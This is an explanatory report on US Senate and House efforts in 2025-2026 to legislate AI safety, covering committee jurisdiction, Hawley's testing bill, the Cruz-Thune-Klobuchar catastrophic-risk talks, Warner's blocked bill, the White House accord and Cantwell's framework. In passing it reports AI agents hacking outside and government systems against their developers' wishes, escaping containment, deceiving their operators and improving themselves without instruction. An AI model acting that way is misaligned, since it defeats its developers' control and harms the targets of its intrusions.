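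The bill has some serious gaps. It provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News, although testing the most capable models takes expensive computers and scarce experts. It has no specific rules for protecting the model weights that companies would hand over, and a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. The ban covers only models released outside the company, but an AI agent could cause harm while its developer was using it internally.

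### A year in Cruz's committee

S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee even though the Energy Department would run the program. Cruz had argued in 2023 against licenses for AI developers and a new AI agency, and the bill would have the government study both. Neither sponsor sat on Cruz's committee. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action.

The annual defense bill might have offered another route. The Senate was debating it on the day Hawley introduced his bill, but Thune controlled what senators could add. Senate practice limits how many amendments can be pending at once, and U.S. Congress' *Congressional Record* (2025) shows that Thune had filled places with amendments that dealt only with the act's effective date. Majority leaders often do this to keep other senators from offering amendments without the leader's agreement.

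In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. By then, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They were right to appeal to the leaders, because Thune could have brought similar text to the floor without waiting for Cruz.

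The request came at a bad time. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and Trump had just written that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX."

On 30 September, Hawley used his own post on a Homeland Security subcommittee to hold a hearing on AI agents that attack computer systems. The subcommittee formally covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo recommended mandatory testing during development and internal use, which would address the gap in Hawley's bill.

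At the hearing, Blumenthal urged support for the bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley's subcommittee could publicize the problem but could not vote on the bill, which was still with the Commerce Committee. Most of the other Republicans there were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida stressed competition with China.

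### How drafting steers a bill to a chair

Hawley's testing bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee even though the Energy Department would carry it out, because the Senate refers bills by their main subject. Most of the text is about technology and the companies that sell it, which that committee handles.

A liability bill goes to Judiciary, as the AI LEAD Act did. That bill would let people sue AI companies for harm caused by defective products. Hawley and Durbin, who both sat on Judiciary, introduced it on the same day Hawley introduced the testing bill. An export control bill goes to Banking, as the GAIN AI Act did. A bill about AI's effects on jobs can go to the labor committee, where American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act.

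Bills on the same problem can go to different committees, as two bills on children and chatbots did. Hawley's GUARD Act, which relies on age verification and criminal penalties, went to Judiciary, while Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls, went to Commerce. Cruz introduced his bill two days before Judiciary voted on Hawley's.

Bills with criminal penalties don't always go to Judiciary, though. The Take It Down Act created a crime and still went to Commerce, probably because it did so by amending the Communications Act, which Commerce oversees. Drafters can therefore try to influence which committee gets a bill by choosing which law to amend as well as which remedy to use.

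This gives sponsors some choice over which committee chair handles a bill, but rewriting a bill to reach a different chair can weaken the policy. A testing program could find a dangerous flaw before release, while a right to sue normally helps people after they have been harmed. If Hawley had replaced testing with lawsuits to avoid Cruz, it would have been harder to argue that his bill could prevent a catastrophe.

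### Why friendly committees were not enough

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). On 18 June it approved the NO FAKES Act, by Chris Coons of Delaware, Blackburn and others, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The NO FAKES Act would override state laws on AI imitations of people, except for rights to sue that existed by 2 January 2025. Steptoe did not record either bill as passed by the Senate by 3 August.

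Lack of floor time only partly explains why bills stalled. The DEFIANCE Act passed quickly by unanimous consent, and a bill that won every vote in committee seems like a good candidate for the same procedure, but one senator's objection can block it. In September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems without giving the government control of the switch. Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

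Cruz was not the obstacle that day. Two weeks later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had also blocked an AI safety bill by Warner. After an objection, floor time becomes scarce because ending debate can take days that the majority leader would rather spend on nominations or government funding. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy had chosen a narrow bill because he thought a broader one "would be impossible" before the midterm elections.

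The 60-vote threshold is a bigger obstacle for Hawley's testing bill than for KOSA. KOSA had 75 cosponsors by August 2026, easily enough to end a filibuster, but it had spent almost fifteen months in Cruz's committee before he held a vote, so the chair was a greater obstacle than the threshold. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported Hawley's bill, he would need 12 Republicans besides himself, and his own hearing suggested they would be hard to find.

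At the GUARD Act markup, Durbin complained of "a consistent pattern of Big Tech stopping us cold" on the floor, according to the Miami Herald. The bill had no industry support, and NetChoice, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, argued that age verification violates users' right to access speech. Judiciary still approved the bill unanimously. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the delay on the floor, but it works through senators who object or leaders who decline to schedule a vote.

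The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would require chip companies that want to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern to certify first that American buyers had priority. Cruz's committee did not have jurisdiction over it. The Senate included a version in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the final bill in December left it out after the White House reportedly urged Congress to reject it.

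The same defense bill became law with some other AI provisions, including an order for the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. This shows that Armed Services could get a measure about very powerful AI enacted. But the measure governed the Pentagon's own planning and put no duties on AI developers, so their lobbyists had little reason to oppose it.

The SANDBOX Act did not get a committee vote despite White House support. Hawley's testing bill had also been waiting for almost a year when Trump dismissed the danger of an AI takeover. Trump's attitude probably made Republicans less willing to support Hawley's bill, but Cruz could keep it off his agenda without a White House veto.

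### What thirteen bills cannot settle

Both bills in the table that deal directly with testing advanced models went to Commerce, and neither got a vote there. The bills that Judiciary approved were about children and deepfakes, and Commerce approved bills on those subjects too. A bill's subject therefore predicts its progress about as well as its committee does. Hawley and Blumenthal won a unanimous vote for the GUARD Act after getting none for their testing bill, but the two bills had different subjects as well as different committee chairs, so comparing them doesn't separate the two explanations.

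The choice of bills also makes the committees look more productive than they are. Most of the thirteen attracted press attention because they had moved or had prominent sponsors. Of the 15 Senate bills in Steptoe's section on civil liberties and consumer protection, counting two versions of the NO FAKES Act, only the Take It Down and DEFIANCE Acts had passed the Senate. Some of the others probably stalled because nobody pushed for them, which is hard to distinguish from a chair's opposition.

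Hawley's next bill could help distinguish between the two explanations. In late September 2026 he announced legislation to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to both. It would probably go to Judiciary. If that committee approved it, a bill about dangerous AI agents would have advanced under a chair other than Cruz. It would still need the floor time, votes and presidential signature that other approved bills have lacked.

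## Catastrophic-risk talks, a blocked bill and a change of majority, September to December 2026

In 2024 Cruz called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical." By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, who had written the Take It Down Act with him. They did not agree on a bill before the November election, in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress.

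### Why Cruz began to negotiate

By the end of July, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly been ready to propose a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. It objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to have a company's activity stopped by injunction.

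OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that same month, and more cases followed, including intrusions into government systems. None was a catastrophe, but AI agents had hacked real targets against their developers' wishes, which made the danger harder to dismiss as theoretical.

Pressure on Congress rose sharply in the second week of September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. He was leaving partly because people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Coxon was reporting his colleagues' beliefs and added little technical evidence, but he worked at a leading laboratory, and the heads of several large AI companies soon called for slower development. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September.

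The resignation therefore sped up talks that were already under way. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), Gold's sources considered it the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the midterms. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress, publicly and privately, for a national safety framework.

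Thune's support mattered beyond the committee because, as majority leader, he decided which bills reached the Senate floor. He had once chaired the Commerce Committee, and the new draft built on the AI bill that he and Klobuchar had moved through it in 2024. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he said of frontier models on 14 September, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He still wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always talk about the worst case.

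Cruz was probably also motivated by the draft's override of some state laws, which he had failed to achieve in 2025. Democrats were unlikely to accept an override without federal duties in return. He wrote on X that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." He did not mention cyberattacks or AI systems escaping control, although such incidents had caused much of the alarm.

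### The reported terms of the draft

The senators had not released their text by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The table gives the terms that people close to the talks described to Reuters, as reported in Rozen's article of 14 September and the earlier *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The sources all spoke anonymously, some were lobbyists with an interest in the outcome, and the terms were still under negotiation.

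| Term | What it would do | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Senate aides |
| Proof and audits | Let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| Power to block a model | Let the government stop the release of models it considers unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court | Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks |
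| Override of state laws | Stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | Senate aides and a lobbyist |

The bill would have applied only to the most advanced models. Its central duty was for developers to take reasonable precautions, as ordinary negligence law requires. If a developer's own tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer might train the model to refuse such requests and watch for customers who try to get around the refusals. The Commerce Secretary could then ask for evidence that these measures work and send auditors to try to defeat them.

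A duty of this kind covers dangers that no regulator has listed yet, but nobody knows in advance what it requires. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable," and companies might disagree with the government about whether the developer in the example could release its model before fixing the problem. The duty would also have faced opposition in the House, where Republicans had just removed a duty of care from their own child-safety package.

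Much also depended on whether the government could block a model before going to court. If it could, a dangerous model would stay off the market during the lawsuit. If it had to persuade a judge first, the company might release the model before the ruling, and if people could download it, the company could not recall every copy. The FRONTIER Act resolved this by letting the Commerce Secretary act immediately for up to 45 days. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

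The reported override was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. States could presumably have kept their rules on hiring software or children's chatbots. But California's and New York's laws on frontier models deal with the same catastrophic risks as the draft, so the draft would probably have overridden at least parts of them.

### What Cantwell and the safety groups demanded

Cantwell had given the negotiators comments but was not one of them. She made her concerns public on X on 9 September, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). She wanted the bill to require scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. She opposed a light-touch approach, and also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

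Klobuchar also said that developers should have to work with government experts to test their models. The draft, as the aides described it, allowed the Commerce Secretary to send auditors but apparently did not require it. Trump was calling concern about AI a "hoax," and a Secretary who shared his view could have chosen not to send any auditors. The override of state laws would still have taken effect.

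On 16 September, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), the group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signers included Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on the dangers of advanced AI, as well as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. The letter set out three minimum conditions for a federal law:

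- The government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent auditors must examine advanced models, and the audits must be mandatory.
- States must remain free to go further than the federal rules.

The signers argued that companies had not been fully open about cases where they lost control of unreleased models, so voluntary disclosure could not be trusted. They also wanted more scrutiny of models before companies use them internally, which is sensible because an AI agent can break out of its developer's systems long before its public release.

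Their first condition would be hard to meet quickly. Kratsios had told Cruz's committee a year earlier that the government could not yet fully evaluate AI models, and an agency can't write a good safety standard for something it can't measure. A general duty of care would at least apply while the agency learned. Congress could also combine the two approaches by imposing the duty immediately and ordering NIST to replace parts of it with specific standards as tests improved.

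The condition about state laws was the harder one for Cruz. He wanted a federal bill partly because it would override state rules, whereas the signers would accept federal rules only as a minimum. The override gave Democrats who listened to these groups a reason to vote no, but the bill would have lost much of its appeal to Cruz without it.

### Why the talks stalled

In mid-September the House had only one week of business scheduled before the 3 November election, and the Senate had only three. House Republican leaders gave no sign of extending the session, and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican sponsor, doubted that extra weeks would produce a law.

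Trump made the effort look less worthwhile by saying on 14 September that the government already had enough power over AI companies, and by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Rozen took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police." John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, did not expect a bill to be ready for a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI regulation was not discussed in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

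Cruz said that day that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but it depended on whether the parties could agree. Everett and Gold described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

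As chair, Cruz could have put a draft on the agenda without Klobuchar's consent. But a filibuster would probably have blocked a bill that only Republicans approved, and he wanted to save markups for bills that could become law. A public markup might still have been useful, because it would have shown what each side would accept and given outside experts a text to criticize.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

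Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to bypass the Commerce Committee on the day the stall became public. In July he had announced a bill to require government testing of the most advanced models. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) described the bill as part of a wider AI plan central to his reelection campaign. He first planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass a safety bill, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026).

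On 29 September Warner asked for unanimous consent, which one senator can refuse, to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill was so new that it had no number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported its main terms:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.
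- Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- Frontier developers would put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

A company that wanted to release a model on 1 March, for example, would have to give the board access by 15 January. Six weeks is enough time to run many tests for dangerous knowledge or hacking skills, but perhaps not to fix what they find. Because the deadline depends on the release date, the access rule might not help with a model that causes harm while its developer is still using it internally. The duty to report incidents might cover that, but only after the harm had occurred.

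Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had spoken to wanted to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, argued that companies approaching enormous stock offerings could not be expected to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to reduce the risks and said the bill could be part of a broader approach.

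Cruz objected, which ended the request. He said he shared the concern about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. He argued that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner." He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

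Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable, because passing the bill that afternoon would have created a new regulator without a hearing, a markup or any amendments. But in 2025 he had put the moratorium into the tax bill without a markup, and his own catastrophic-risk talks were also private.

The concern about concentrated power deserves more weight, because officials could abuse a power to hold back a company's products. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges." Earlier in 2026 the administration had placed export controls on two Anthropic models and later lifted them, so government restrictions on particular models were a realistic possibility. But courts can be slow, and few judges know how to assess an AI system. Letting the board act quickly and giving the company a prompt hearing before a judge would address both concerns. The reported draft might eventually have included something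 similar, so this disagreement looks easier to resolve than the one over state laws.

Cruz did not need his chairmanship to stop the bill, since any senator could have objected. Another Republican might well have objected if he hadn't, and the House had shown no interest in taking up a Senate bill before the election. Warner had probably expected to lose, but his request forced Cruz, a Republican leader on AI, to give his reasons in public five weeks before the election. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, and Belmore reported that two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate.

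On the day of Warner's request, Josh Hawley, whose own testing bill was still waiting in Cruz's committee, published an op-ed supporting mandatory testing before release. The idea therefore had some support outside the Democratic Party, though Roll Call described Hawley only as "at least one Republican" who held that view.

### The White House accord

While the Senate was considering Warner's request, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with the heads of AI and technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which the White House published that day. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take, which Johnson described as strong internal controls with several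 layers of internal and outside review.

The accord is voluntary. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the industry to regulate itself, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The document acknowledges that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Supporters of a law can quote that wording, but it sets no date.

In early December the administration added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

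The accord is progress, and it came faster than Congress would have acted. Outside audits were one of the safety groups' three conditions. But the accord is voluntary, and each auditor works for the company that hires it. Companies can leave if they find the standards inconvenient, and the accord doesn't cover those that never signed.

### Two plans in October

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. It contained no legislative text, and a Democratic committee aide said it might become more than one bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework would have NIST write safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as loss of control and agents that escape secure test environments. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that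 developers met the standards.

Developers would also have to publish their models' risks and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model upgrades itself or builds other models without being told to by a person. Systems capable of improving themselves past their safety controls would get closer review. The aide thought national security experts should test whether a model could help design a weapon, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators.

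Cantwell had not decided how to enforce the standards, though civil or criminal penalties were possible. That is a large gap, because the size of the penalty largely determines whether a rich company will accept a delay to an important product. The framework requires NIST's standards to address open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify, but continuous testing is difficult once thousands of people are running their own versions.

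The plan went well beyond what Cantwell had supported in February, when she cosponsored Todd Young's bill to have the government's testing center develop voluntary standards. Cruz had warned in 2024 that voluntary standards do not stay voluntary, and Cantwell's new framework would make NIST's standards compulsory. But it would do so through an open vote in Congress rather than the quiet pressure from officials that Cruz had feared.

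The table shows who would decide what counts as safe under four of the autumn's plans.

| Plan | Who would set the safety rules | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar draft | Developers first, under a general duty of care that the Commerce Secretary could check | Government auditors, if the Secretary sent them |
| Warner's bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The board would have access 45 days before release |
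| White House accord | Each company, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow | The companies and outside reviewers |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | The government and outside groups, continuously |

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), model evaluators would not need a license under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

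The court requirement fits Anthropic's reported objection in July to an ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department. It also resembles Cruz's call for independent judges, although nothing shows that they coordinated. The requirement would protect a company from a hostile administration, which Anthropic had some reason to fear, but the government would have to prove an emergency before it could act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

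### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, starting in January 2027. Cantwell was in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, but some of her colleagues wanted a new committee to handle AI.

By 29 September, before the election, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). A select committee is one that the Senate sets up for a particular subject. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the proposal in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. In the letter, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he argued that the next leader needed a "day-one plan" for AI, including independent evaluation of models and protection against cyberattacks and biological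 threats. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, instead proposed a joint House-Senate committee. She modeled it on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

These proposals could create committees with very different powers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, which made it one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. Most select committees can only investigate, hold hearings and publish reports. Hickenlooper wanted a committee with "power and resources" that would complement the existing ones, but he did not say in his letter whether it could approve legislation. If it couldn't, a bill to test frontier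 models would still go to Commerce, and the new committee could do little more than publicize the problem.

Cruz rejected the idea, saying that moving the subject out of existing committees "makes no sense," according to AP's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Some Democrats who expected to become chairs in January also had doubts. Cruz and these Democrats had a stake in the decision, because a new committee with legislative power would take work away from theirs. But they also had a good practical argument. The Commerce Committee already oversees NIST and has staff who have worked on AI bills for years. A new panel would have to hire experts and settle its boundaries with Judiciary, Banking and Armed Services, which could take months that its supporters say the country does not have.

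The case for a new committee is strongest for AI problems that cross committees' jurisdictions. A single incident, such as an AI agent stealing a company's data, raises questions about testing, criminal law and national security that now belong to three committees. A select committee could examine them together. It would also make the Senate less dependent on one chair's priorities, though the new committee's own chair would have influence too. The Senate would normally create the committee by resolution, which opponents could also filibuster.

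### The House proposals in November

House members produced two proposals in November, a revised FRONTIER Act and an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Both would leave stronger state laws in place, reversing the bargain in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

The change answered the main objection of the safety groups, who had asked for federal rules as a minimum. It also removed most of what Cruz and many companies hoped to gain. Developers would have to follow the federal law and could still face stricter rules in California or New York. Some companies might accept that in return for clear federal standards, but Cruz had said on 29 September that a federal law must deal with the patchwork of state laws. So Democrats would have to find Republican votes elsewhere or offer him some limit on state laws.

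Other House members started organizing for the new Congress. George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, joined Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can help members agree on a bill's text before it reaches committee, though it cannot approve bills. Moran had already worked with Ted Lieu on a bill to require a "kill switch" in frontier models. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubted that Congress would ever regulate an industry that helps fund its members' campaigns.

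### What changes in January

Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup after the election, but by December members of Congress were already previewing what the next Congress would do about AI, according to Newsweek. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. This includes the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, Young's bill on voluntary standards and the child-safety bills that Cruz's committee approved in August. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but they will get new numbers and start over in committee.

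If Cantwell becomes chair, she will decide which bills get a markup. Cruz could reintroduce the SANDBOX Act from the minority, but he would need her cooperation to get a committee vote. A testing bill would have a much easier start under Cantwell than it had under Cruz.

Passing a bill on the Senate floor would remain difficult. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, which would still leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Hawley might provide one. Thune and Cruz had both said they wanted a catastrophic-risk bill, so they might vote for a version that limited state laws. Trump will be president until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. In a full Senate that means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans.
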